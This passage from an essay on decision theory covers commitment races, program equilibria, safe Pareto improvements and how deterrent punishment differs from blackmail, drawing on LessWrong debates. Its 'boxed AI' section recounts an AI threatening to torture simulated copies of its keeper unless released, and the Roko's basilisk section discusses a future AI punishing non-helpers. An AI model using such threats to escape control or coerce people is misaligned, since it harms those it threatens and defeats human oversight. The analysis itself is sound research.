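Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) gave this problem its usual name in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their situation arose, including whether somebody engineered it against them. He calls them bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they care enough about their reputation. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, the first such agent to throw out its steering wheel wins.

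The race depends on what each agent has learned when it commits, which may differ from the chronological order of events. An agent that works out its opponent's commitment before choosing will adapt to it, so each wants to choose before learning much about the other. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a great many commitments at once. An agent that wants the advantage of committing before learning much has to decide how long to think first, and thinking longer risks discovering an opponent's commitment and giving way to it.

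The punishment game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that a player who waits gives way to one who has committed, and that if both wait, honesty and unpunished cheating are equally likely. These illustrative assumptions give the following payoffs.

| | Responder commits to punishing | Responder waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Offender commits to cheating** | −2, −13 | 4, −10 |
| **Offender waits** | 0, 0 | 2, −5 |

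This is a version of Chicken. The offender gains by committing if it thinks the responder's chance of committing is below 50 per cent, and the responder gains by committing if it thinks the offender's chance is below 62.5 per cent. Suppose each thinks the other has a 25 per cent chance of committing. The offender then expects 2.5 from committing and 1.5 from waiting, while the responder expects −3.25 from committing and −6.25 from waiting. Both calculate correctly and commit, and they end up with −2 and −13, the worst result in the table for each of them.

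In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish bullying heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Each agent's punishment policy looks defensive, but when the agents meet years later, they go to war over the difference between the two definitions.

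One objection is that sensible agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early acts on agents before they become sensible. Another objection is that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an agent able to rewrite its own code can bind itself far more easily than a person, and that people do fight, especially where nobody keeps order. He describes the post's claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held.

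### Whether updatelessness helps

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that the problem would not disappear for sufficiently capable agents, as some people had expected it to because such agents would be updateless. An agent can avoid conflict by letting its action depend on what the other player does, but this lets the other player steer it. Fixing its action in advance preserves its bargaining power but risks conflict. Soto considers a compromise in which the agent learns everything and then chooses which information to use, but this fails because the choice would depend on what the agent had learned. An agent can also lose its advantage without observing anything, since thinking about the other side's incentives can reveal what the other side will do.

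Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see updatelessness as a fear of information. An updateless agent reacts to news in the way its past self would have wanted, so it can learn anything without being worse off, unless someone is perversely punishing it for learning. Soto agreed that the agent can learn freely, but he had meant that it must decide in advance whether to let what it learns affect its acts, and the right decision varies with its prior. Agents with different priors may choose policies that clash, and he knew of no convincing argument that very capable agents would converge on compatible ones. As agents get better at coordinating, he said, they also get better at finding ways to take slightly more than their share. He compared the task to trying to beat a copy of yourself at Go, which gets no easier as you improve.

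Another proposal in that discussion was to update on calculations while remaining updateless about observations. An agent built this way would have no reason to avoid thinking. Soto objected that others might still choose to exploit it. The punishment game supports his objection, because if the responder calculates that the offender is stubborn and updates on that, it will not punish the cheating. An offender who knows this has the incentive that Dai described.

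Yudkowsky's more constructive answer uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. He considers $5 fair. If the proposer demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths, so the proposer earns slightly less than $5 on average. The proposer cannot do better by committing earlier, because the response is the same whenever the commitment was made. In the punishment game, the corresponding policy is to punish just over two thirds of the time, which leaves a stubborn offender slightly worse off than honesty would.

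This works best if the players agree on what is fair. Suppose each thinks it deserves $6 of the $10. When one demands $6, the other thinks the first deserves only $4, so it accepts with a probability slightly below two thirds. Both get nothing about a third of the time, which is much better than certain conflict but still a considerable waste. In the punishment game, the offender has no comparable claim to the 4, so honesty is a natural baseline, although an offender who thinks it is owed something may disagree.

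Dai replied that he didn't know how to generalise Yudkowsky's reasoning into a decision theory, even informally, and that everyone who had worked on the problem seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he couldn't resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have. Kokotajlo was more hopeful, because bullying is worthwhile only if enough other agents will yield, and he expected real agents to have acquired defences from their history. Another participant objected that the would-be bullies may have made equally firm commitments against compromising, because those commitments looked advantageous at the time.

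*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally claimed that an agent could escape the race by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster, which seems a more realistic aim than ending the race.

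### Programs that read each other

In the collision above, each player has to guess the other's policy. Game theorists have also studied the opposite case, in which players can read each other's policies. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitment to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining and Nigel Howard's 1971 treatment of the prisoner's dilemma. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz formalized the idea as program equilibrium. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

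The following program enforces honesty in the punishment game. Both players submit the same text, which contains instructions for both roles.

```
Agreed result: the offender does not cheat,
               and the responder punishes any cheating.

Read the other player's program.
If it is identical to this program:
    play this role's part in the agreed result.
Otherwise:
    as offender, cheat;
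    as responder, punish any cheating.
```

An offender that submits any other program is certain to be punished if it cheats, so it can get at most 0, which is what it gets now. A responder that submits any other program will be cheated and can get at most −10, compared with 0 now. Neither gains by switching. Submitting a program binds the players, since nobody can rewrite the responder's program after the cheating. The model therefore shows which policies would be in equilibrium, but not why an agent that can't bind itself this way would carry out a punishment.

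Unfortunately, the program works just as well with a different agreed result. If its first two lines are replaced with "the offender cheats, and the responder does not punish", the responder gets −10 and still can't do better by submitting another program. The offender gets 4 and would get at most 0 from another program, so the responder's threat to punish now keeps the offender on a program that cheats the responder.

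Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind, known as a folk theorem after similar theorems about repeated games. By this theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of the players' strategies, possibly with independent randomising, produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that these are also the outcomes that can persist in repeated games.

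In the punishment game, the minimax payoffs are 0 for the offender and −10 for the responder. The theorem therefore allows complete honesty, unpunished cheating and a range of mixtures. In one such equilibrium, the offender cheats five times in six and the responder punishes two thirds of the time. The offender's average payoff is then 5/6 × (4 − 4) = 0, and the responder's is −5/6 × (10 + 2) = −10. Compared with honesty, the responder is 10 worse off and the offender gains nothing. The equilibrium holds because each program would hold the other player to the same payoff if that player deviated, so the kind of threat that can deter cheating can also deter players from abandoning a wasteful arrangement.

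### Programs that tolerate differences

Programs that check for identical text are also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two such programs, one in C++ and one in Python, that defect against each other although they follow the same rule. In the punishment game, a stray comma in one player's copy would lead the offender to cheat and the responder to punish, leaving them with −2 and −13.

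A more tolerant program examines what the other program does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In the prisoner's dilemma, it searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

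When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both cooperate if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof of the other's cooperation first. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that the two copies cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, each copy will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true.

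Proving things about an opaque program, such as the large neural networks Cooper and colleagues mention, may be impossible in practice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. A simpler alternative is to run the other program and see what it does. But if two programs both did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld solved this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. With ε at 5 per cent, a chain of such programs simulating each other ends after an average of 19 simulations.

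Punishment becomes harder with three players. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. A lone defector gets 11 if nobody reacts and 8 if only player 1 punishes it, so player 1's penalty alone is not enough to deter defection. If the other cooperator also responds by defecting, the penalty and the lost cooperation together leave the original defector with 5. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 cannot tell whom to punish, because player 2 may have defected unprovoked or may be punishing player 3 for something player 3 did in a deeper simulation.

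Simulating both other players doesn't help with the original method, because each simulation would start nearly two more on average and the process might never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each program can then reconstruct a history of play, as if the players had met repeatedly, and identify who defected first. They prove that such programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax level. Without shared randomness, simulation can't reproduce all of Tennenholtz's equilibria.

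These results make good equilibria less fragile, but bad ones survive too. Duclaux and colleagues therefore ask which equilibrium a population would reach. They study eight programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 3 while its victim gets −1. The equilibria fall into three groups. Players always cooperate in the first and always defect in the second. The third is a single mixture in which both players cooperate 11 times in 18 and average 1.5 each.

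They then simulate populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. From random starting populations, every run with the eight programs ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5 per cent of runs with ten programs. Some of the results assume an answer to an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite answer, 95.9 per cent of the runs with eight programs still reached full cooperation.

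This is encouraging for the prisoner's dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the punishment game, however, the offender and responder prefer different equilibria, so success in the prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence of success there. Selection by payoff also does nothing to keep the share of punishers above two thirds when nobody cheats, because responders that would punish then earn exactly as much as those that would not. If the share drifts below that level, offenders start to gain by cheating.

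### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to reduce the harm from disagreement, since the players may never agree on an equilibrium. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) introduces this idea with a friend who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play, without knowing how they would play either. Sometimes one game is better for both of them however they would play. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called switching to such a game a safe Pareto improvement. For example, two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery for it, with each party's chance equal to its chance of winning the war. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments verifiable afterwards.

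DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how players can fail to coordinate even with complete transparency. In their example, two players are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first player 3 and the second 1, slot 2 reverses these payoffs, slot 3 gives each 1, and failing to agree gives both nothing. Each player thinks the other will probably submit a program that demands its owner's favourite slot but yields to a program that never compromises. Each therefore submits a program that never compromises, and they don't meet. The programs can read each other perfectly, but the players had to choose them before knowing what they would face, so the commitment race happens when they submit them.

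Their remedy is a renegotiating program, which has a default program and a rule for replacing bad results with better ones. When it is paired with another program of this type, it computes the result the two defaults would produce. If both rules replace that result with the same improvement, it does its part to bring that about. Otherwise it follows its default. In the scheduling example, both rules might replace a failure to agree with slot 3.

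Players may worry that being willing to renegotiate will weaken their position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will use some renegotiating program if players are certain that others won't punish renegotiation itself, and if they choose it when it makes no difference to their expected payoff. Under similar assumptions, each player gets at least as much as it would in its worst efficient outcome, where an efficient outcome is one that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else. They also show that no higher payoff can be guaranteed in general.

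In the punishment game, the efficient outcomes run from honesty to unpunished cheating, so the guarantee is 0 for the offender and −10 for the responder. That is better for both than the −2 and −13 they would otherwise get when both commit and collide. But replacing the collision in the earlier table with 0 and −10 also changes the incentive to commit, because neither player can then lose by committing, and each gains if the other waits. If both commit for this reason, they get 0 and −10 every time, which is worse for both than the 2 and −5 from waiting. The proofs hold each player's beliefs about the other's program fixed, so they don't rule out this effect.

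An improvement that preserves the players' incentives would avoid that problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, build such improvements from what they call token games. The players choose symbolic moves, having committed to turn each combination of symbols into real actions. One of their examples is a version of Chicken with these payoffs:

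| Moves | Original payoffs | Token-game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Every token payoff is half the original plus 2.5. This leaves each player's preferences among moves and gambles unchanged, so they should choose as they would have in the original game. Nobody is worse off in any row, and the players needn't agree on who would have swerved. The players produce the new payoffs by randomising, by making payments and by using an extra move that one player would normally never choose.

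In the punishment game, honesty and unpunished cheating are both efficient, so an improvement must leave the payoffs from both unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that when the payoffs from two outcomes are fixed in this way, no token game can preserve the players' incentives and improve on the original, even if the players can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff. The players therefore cannot make the conflict between a stubborn offender and a committed punisher less harmful without changing the incentives that lead to it.

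Payments between the players make an improvement possible. Suppose they can transfer payoff one for one, and agree to play a token game that keeps the offender's payoffs and multiplies the responder's by 0.4. If the responder lets a symbolic offence pass, the offender stays honest in the real game and the responder pays it 4, so the offender gets 4 and the responder gets −4. If the responder symbolically punishes the offence, they carry out the real cheating and punishment 48 per cent of the time, and the offender always pays the responder 1.04. On average, the offender then gets −2 and the responder gets −5.2. If the offender is symbolically honest, both get 0. The offender has the same incentives as before, and the responder loses 60 per cent less whenever the offender chooses to cheat.

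The agreement requires a responder to give something up in exchange for honesty in some cases, which an agent with a general policy of refusing threats might reject. The offender also gains nothing in any outcome, so it has no positive reason to sign. Even a small reward for signing would leave the responder worse off whenever the offender would have been honest anyway, so the improvement would no longer be safe.

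## Telling punishment from blackmail

A responder that punishes cheating follows the rule "if you cheat me, I will harm you at a loss to myself", and a blackmailer follows the rule "if you don't pay me, I will harm you at a loss to myself". An updateless agent often has reason to adopt the first rule and to ignore people who adopt the second. To do both, it must tell the two rules apart, and it can't do this by looking at the payoffs.

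Suppose a blackmailer's victim owns something worth 4 to the victim and 10 to the blackmailer. The blackmailer threatens to do 6 in damage unless the victim hands it over. Carrying out the threat would leave the blackmailer worse off by 3. These figures match the two-stage game.

| Punishment | Offender, responder | Blackmail | Victim, blackmailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offender stays honest | 0, 0 | Victim pays | −4, 10 |
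| Offender cheats, no punishment | 4, −10 | Victim refuses, no harm follows | 0, 0 |
| Offender cheats, then punishment | −2, −13 | Victim refuses, then harm | −6, −3 |

Each of the victim's payoffs is 4 less than the offender's, and each of the blackmailer's is 10 more than the responder's. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change its preferences, so a theory whose advice depends only on preferences and beliefs must give the same advice in both games. The condition for adopting a policy of punishment, r · h > s · c, therefore also applies to blackmail. For blackmail, r is the share of victims who pay only if they expect harm, s is the share who never pay, and h is the 10 that the blackmailer gains. With r = 0.5 and s = 0.2, a selfish UDT agent would gain 5 − 0.6 = 4.4 on average by becoming a blackmailer.

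The victim's side has the same problem. An agent that ignores every threat, including threats of punishment, is a stubborn offender. If all offenders were stubborn, r would be zero and a UDT agent would have no reason to punish anyone.

### The boxed AI

The 2010 exchange about adding punishment to TDT grew out of a thought experiment. An artificial intelligence runs on a sealed computer and can communicate with its keeper, Dave, only through a text terminal. It tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and put them all in the situation he was in five minutes ago. Any copy that decides not to release it will then suffer a thousand subjective years of torture. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

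Yudkowsky answered that he always presses the reset button in such situations, so he will never be in one, because an AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would know that the threat was pointless. Dai pointed out that the AI might already have simulated Dave and acted on the result, in which case resetting it would come too late for the copies. He also saw a wider problem, which is that threats to torture simulated people can work on an AI that cares about people but not on one that wants only to make paperclips.

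Yudkowsky replied that the correct answer seemed obvious: "I ignore all threats of blackmail, but respond to offers of positive-sum trades". But he was not sure how to derive it, because the derivation relied on parts of TDT and UDT that nobody had worked out. He has kept to the rule since. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes him as writing that an agent benefits from being able to respond to positive-sum offers, but not from being able to respond to threats.

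Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, which uses "logical decision theory" for the family that includes TDT and UDT, describes an organisation run by published software that never gives in to blackmail. The refusal is supposed to follow from the software's general way of evaluating decisions, without a special case in the code. That would be the derivation Yudkowsky lacked in 2010, but the calculation for UDT gives a weaker result. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can spend $500 to destroy all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 not to do it. Suppose that some people in Alice's position threaten Bob only if they expect him to pay, and others threaten him and follow through regardless. Compared with paying, a policy of refusing saves Bob $1,000 for each person of the first kind and loses him an extra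 $9,000 for each of the second, so he should refuse only if the first kind are more than nine times as common. UDT recommends ignoring threats when most of them depend on being heeded. That is probably true of many threats, but it is an assumption about the people who make them.

### Why the harm began

One reply to Yudkowsky proposed distinguishing threats from trades by motive. In the example, an AI creates a billion beings, starts to torture them, and then offers to stop for good in exchange for something. One should refuse if the AI began the torture in order to blackmail, but accept if it began because it enjoys torture, since the offer then benefits both sides.

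Someone agreed, but added that the test then "reaches into the arbitrary past", since an agent might have decided a billion years ago to enjoy something in order to have better material for blackmail. In the two-stage game, carrying out the threat costs the blackmailer 3, but a blackmailer that values doing harm at 5 still gains 2. It is therefore telling the victim what it will actually do if the victim refuses, and the victim does better to pay 4 than to lose 6. If victims pay in such cases, blackmailers have a reason to start valuing harm.

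A participant in a later discussion suggested asking whether the agent would have acquired the taste if it had not expected its victims to respond. If it would not, the taste is part of the blackmail. This closes the loophole in principle, but the answer then depends on a history that the victim usually can't know.

Some histories also contain no intention to blackmail anyone. A photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple in order to sell the pictures to them is a blackmailer. Another may have caught the couple by accident, and charges them to suppress a picture he would otherwise publish. Suppose that photographers who happen to work where couples meet in secret make a profit and the rest go out of business. The survivors never planned to extort money, but the payments explain why they are there.

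Motive also doesn't distinguish punishment from blackmail. The responder in the two-stage game adopts its policy to change what offenders do, just as a blackmailer adopts one to change what a target does. One writer accepted this and argued that the threat of prison, where it exists only to deter, would not work on smarter people. A commenter objected that the state would still have an interest in carrying out its threats as a lesson to others. The reply was that a society of such people would overthrow a government that did something unfair. This reply uses fairness, rather than motive, to distinguish punishment from blackmail.

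### What would have happened without the threat

A related test compares the threatened act with what the threatener would have done if threatening were impossible. Elhauge (2015) applies a version of this test to the law in *Contrived Threats v. Uncontrived Warnings*, which tries to explain why courts condemn some threats to do something lawful and allow others. He argues that such a threat is coercive only when it is contrived, meaning that the threatened act would not have occurred if nobody could make the threat. On his account, contrived blackmail threats are always coercive and invalid. Uncontrived ones benefit both parties to the bargain, and he bases the objection to them on harm to third parties.

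The test works well for warnings. A lender who will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage would repossess it anyway, to recover the money. A landlord evicts a tenant who stops paying so that he can let the rooms to someone else. Someone who ignores all threats, and mistakes these warnings for threats, would soon lose their home.

But deterrent punishment is contrived. Once cheated, the responder loses 3 by punishing, and it would do so only if its policy could influence someone. Only a responder that likes punishing passes the test, because it would punish anyway. The test therefore treats a policy adopted purely to prevent cheating as coercion and a vindictive responder's threat as fair warning. Elhauge need not accept this, since his article concerns threats that induce agreements, but this result makes the test a poor guide for a UDT agent that wants to punish cheating and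 resist blackmail.

Another proposal distinguishes extortion from trade by the reputation that would benefit the target. In extortion, the target would be better off if others knew that it never responds to such demands, whereas in trade it would be better off if others knew that it responds to offers. So Bob wants a reputation for refusing, and a shopkeeper wants one for selling. However, an offender would also be better off with a reputation for ignoring punishment, because a responder that could recognise such an offender, and had no need to discourage imitators, would let it keep its 4. The proposal therefore classifies punishment as extortion.

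### The no-influence baseline

Dai thought the obvious baseline for separating threats from offers was the outcome in which each party goes about its own business without trying to influence, threaten or cooperate with the other. A threat would push the other party below that baseline, and a trade would raise both above it. He used this baseline to explain why an AI that cares about people seems at a disadvantage. An opponent can push it much further below the baseline than it can push the opponent, like a kidnapper with a hundred hostages bargaining with one who holds a single hostage.

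Another participant doubted that the baseline meant anything in decision theory, because an offer to make 100 paperclips can equally be described as a threat to make 900 fewer than one could. Humans may naturally treat inaction as the default, but it is only one of many counterfactuals an agent could consider, and an agent facing a threat already knows that the default did not happen. Dai answered that the baseline describes what the world would be like after a particular change, and that this need not disqualify it. He admitted that he was not entirely sure why it qualified, except that it seemed intuitively obvious.

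The objection is correct about the payoffs, since shifting the zero turns the punishment game into the blackmail game. A baseline may still be useful, but one has to choose it, and whether punishment counts as blackmail depends on the choice. If going about one's own business includes taking whatever one can, the offender cheats, and the baseline is 4 for the offender and −10 for the responder. A policy of punishing lowers the offender's payoff from 4 to 0, so it counts as blackmail. If each party instead acts as it would if the other did not exist, there is nobody to cheat and both get 0. An honest offender is no worse off than that, and it is cheating that pushes somebody below the baseline. The victim in the blackmail game would get 0 under either baseline, and the threat leaves it with −4 or −6.

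Imagining the other party's absence therefore sorts these two cases in the expected way. In everyday terms, one can ask whether one would regret that the other person had ever turned up. One would regret meeting a protection racket, which has to create the risk of fire, but not an insurer, who only describes it. Yet the test gives strange results in other cases. If a passer-by refuses to pull a drowning child out of a pond for less than $1,000, the parents are still better off than if nobody had passed by, so the demand counts as an offer of trade. Many people would call it extortion, because they think the passer-by ought to rescue the child and treat that as the default. When firefighters strike, each side can accuse the other of endangering the public, because they disagree about what each owes the other.

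These cases suggest that the baseline people use is partly a moral or legal view of what each party is entitled to. One contributor argued that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their behaviour to a default they know. But this baseline is an additional input to the decision theory. Someone sceptical of the whole approach suggested that "blackmail" is just what a person's refusal to cooperate feels like from the inside, so advice not to respond to blackmail relies mostly on an intuition that nobody has explained.

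### Refusing an unfair offer

The ultimatum game falls between punishment and blackmail, because neither player owned the $10 beforehand. If either player were absent, neither would get anything, so even an offer of $1 leaves both above that baseline. A responder who rejects the offer gives up $1 to deny the proposer $9.

A CDT responder accepts $1. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, explains that an updateless responder can do much better against a CDT proposer that can predict it. If the responder adopts a policy of rejecting anything below $9, the proposer's best offer is $9. The reasoning that protects the responder from a stingy proposer therefore also lets it extort nearly everything from a compliant one. Two updateless players who both reasoned this way would be in a commitment race.

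Yudkowsky's way out is the policy of accepting unfair offers only some of the time. The fair share of $5 is the Shapley value, meaning the average of what each player adds when the players join in every possible order. The responder accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

(5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

For an offer of $4, the formula gives the earlier figure of just under five sixths. The table lists the formula's results beside acceptance rates from an experiment that Yudkowsky cites. "Proposer's average" is the amount the proposer can expect on average from each offer.

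| Offer | Accepted under the formula | Proposer's average | Accepted in the experiment | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

Rejection is costly punishment here, and the formula makes it proportionate to the offence. A proposer who demands x dollars more than the fair $5 gains x if the responder accepts, and loses 5 + x if the responder rejects the offer. The proposer breaks even when the probability of rejection is x / (5 + x), which is the offender's gain divided by the penalty, the same g/f as in the two-stage game. The average penalty is then x, so it is $1 for demanding $6 and $4 for demanding $9. The exponent of 1.01 adds a cent or more, which leaves the proposer slightly worse off on average than demanding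 $5 would.

The people in the experiment punished small offences about this much and larger ones far more. Yudkowsky suggests that the extra severity may make sense when some responders are too forgiving. Suppose most responders accept $3 with 70 per cent probability, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90, but a few accept it with 90 per cent probability, which gives an average of $6.30. If more than one responder in fourteen is forgiving, offering $3 is more profitable than offering $5, and the other responders would have to reject $3 more often to prevent that.

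People also took account of what the proposer could have done. They were far more likely to accept $2 when the experimenter had forbidden the proposer to offer more. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes a designed opponent from a natural obstacle. Nobody should refuse a field's harvest because it yields an unfair amount of grain. But if somebody has built a robot that rejects every offer below $9, a proposer should offer it $9 at most 55 per cent of the time, because otherwise people would have a reason to build such robots. Here the test of motive applies to whoever designed the opponent.

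The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up worse off than under a fair one. For example, suppose two players face four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and get 12 each by cooperating throughout or 8 each by defecting throughout. A player who considers 12 each fair should refuse an arrangement that gives it 9 and its partner 14. But if the partner sincerely believes that 11 and 13 would be fair, the player can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the partner. Both then get more than 8, and the partner has no reason to feign the belief, since it would have got 12 by agreeing to the fair division.

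Commenters disputed whether this penalty was itself a form of blackmail. Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player the share that the other thinks it deserves, here 11 and 12, which leaves both better off. One commenter wrote that using Yudkowsky's version instead "seems to be pure blackmail", but defended it. Under Armstrong's proposal, a player's own payoff does not depend on how much it thinks the other deserves, so even a slightly spiteful player can assign the other a very small share without losing anything. Even a tiny penalty for departing from fairness gives such a player a reason not to do this. The same commenter expected the penalty to shrink towards zero between intelligent agents that could fully inspect each other's decision procedures.

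None of these rules specifies how to derive the fair division. *Cooperative Oracles*, a formal treatment of the 2013 proposal, includes in the description of the game a "fair set" for each player, the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. Instead of a derivation, Yudkowsky offers an argument for stability, that no player can gain by claiming more than others consider its fair share.

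### Giving in without rewarding the threat

In 2024 a contributor to LessWrong extended the ultimatum rule to threats in general. The victim works out what the threatener would have got from a fair outcome, and refuses just often enough that the threatener averages less than that. For example, a game of Chicken might give each driver −100 for a crash, 5 for making the other swerve, and 2 for the fair outcome. Against an opponent who has vowed not to swerve, a driver can swerve 97 per cent of the time. The opponent then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the fair payoff of 2, so the vow was a mistake even though the two crash only 3 per cent of the time.

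Under the rule, Bob pays Alice $1,000 just under a third of the time. She loses $500 the rest of the time, so on average she loses a little by making the threat. If she makes it anyway, Bob loses about $7,000 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refused.

Refusing is a costly punishment, as it was for the trading agent threatened with a virus. Alice's offence is making the threat, which would gain her $1,000 if Bob paid. Refusing costs Bob $9,000 more than paying would, and leaves Alice $1,500 worse off. To deter her, he must refuse with a probability above 1,000/1,500, or two thirds, which is again g/f. Punishing cheats and ignoring threats are therefore applications of a single policy, provided that both sides agree on the outcome from which to count offences. If Alice thinks the $1,000 is rightfully hers, she can call Bob's refusal cheating and her button the punishment.

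The rule requires the victim to know the threatener's payoffs. Where they are unknown, its proponent recommends not giving in at all. A critic pointed out that a driver who refused to swerve for a rolling boulder would die, but that agents could exploit any exception by making themselves look like boulders. The answer was to swerve for natural boulders but not for those that somebody set rolling to make drivers swerve, which is sensible but requires the driver to know where the boulder came from.

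### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong contributor called Roko suggested that a future artificial intelligence might punish people who had known it might exist and had failed to help bring it about. Fear of this punishment would supposedly make people help. The argument, known as Roko's basilisk, works only if the AI would punish people even though doing so would by then leave it worse off. A CDT agent would not do this, even if it had rewritten its own code, because the people it would punish made their choices before it existed.

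For an updateless AI, the condition r · h > s · c applies, where h is the value of a person's help and r is the share of people who would help if the AI were going to punish and would not help otherwise. Nobody today can read the code of such an AI or run a copy of it, so someone frightened into helping is responding to a guess about the AI, and would make the same guess whether or not the AI later punished anyone. If nobody's choice depends on the real policy, r is zero, and punishing is a pure loss however valuable the help would have been. The best outcome for the AI would be for people to help because they feared punishment, and for it then not to punish those who didn't help.

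A defender could reply that a good enough reasoner might deduce the AI's policy from general principles, making r slightly more than zero, and that a large enough h would compensate for such a small r. But a person who could follow that reasoning could also adopt a policy of refusing, and each person who does so moves from r to s. People sometimes yield to blackmail and sometimes resist it, so the AI could not count on either response. Somebody would also have to build an AI disposed to extort in this way, and it is unclear why anyone would want to.

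The threat also counts as blackmail under the absence baseline, because people who do nothing to create an AI leave it no worse off than if they had never lived. A cheated responder, by contrast, has lost 10.

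## How others can know that an agent will punish

A policy of punishing deters only offenders who know about it, and the calculations so far mostly assumed that every responsive offender does. Three things can prevent an offender from knowing. The offender may not know how the responder makes decisions, or may think it only probable that the responder would punish. Responders that would never punish can make the same threats as those that would. An offender may also prefer not to find out.

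The commenter who raised the case of the mistaken blackmailer in 2010 also imagined a blackmailer that put the probability of its victim following TDT or UDT slightly below 1 and still thought the attempt worthwhile. In the two-stage game, slight doubt would not be enough to make cheating worthwhile. An offender that gives punishment a probability of 90 per cent expects 4 − 5.4 = −1.4 from cheating, so it stays honest. It would cheat if it put the probability below g/f, which is two thirds here but could be much higher. If it stood to gain 5.9 instead of 4, it would have to be more than 98 per cent sure of punishment to hold back.

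The offender needs to know what the responder believes about the people it meets, as well as which decision theory the responder follows, because a UDT responder punishes only if it expects to meet enough responsive offenders.

### Visibility in the two-stage game

Suppose a responsive offender sees the responder's policy with probability t. Otherwise, it relies on q, the share of responders in the population that punish. Stubborn offenders cheat as before. This model is illustrative, and its results follow from these assumptions by arithmetic.

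If q is below g/f, responsive offenders who can't see the policy cheat everyone. A responder that punishes deters only those who see its policy, and punishing is the better policy when

t · r · h > [(1 − t)r + s] · c.

The left side is the harm the agent avoids by being visible. The right side is what it loses by punishing the stubborn offenders and the responsive ones who couldn't see. With r = 0.5 and s = 0.2, t must be above 0.32.

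If q is above g/f, offenders who can't see the policy stay honest with everyone, including responders that never punish. A lenient responder then loses only to stubborn offenders and to responsive ones who see that it is lenient. Punishing is better when

t · r · h > s · c,

which requires t to be above 0.12. The table gives a responder's average payoff at three levels of visibility.

| Visibility (t) | Few others punish: punishing | Few others punish: leniency | Most others punish: punishing | Most others punish: leniency |
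|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.1 | −7 | −2.6 | −2 |
| 0.2 | −7.8 | −7 | −2.6 | −3 |
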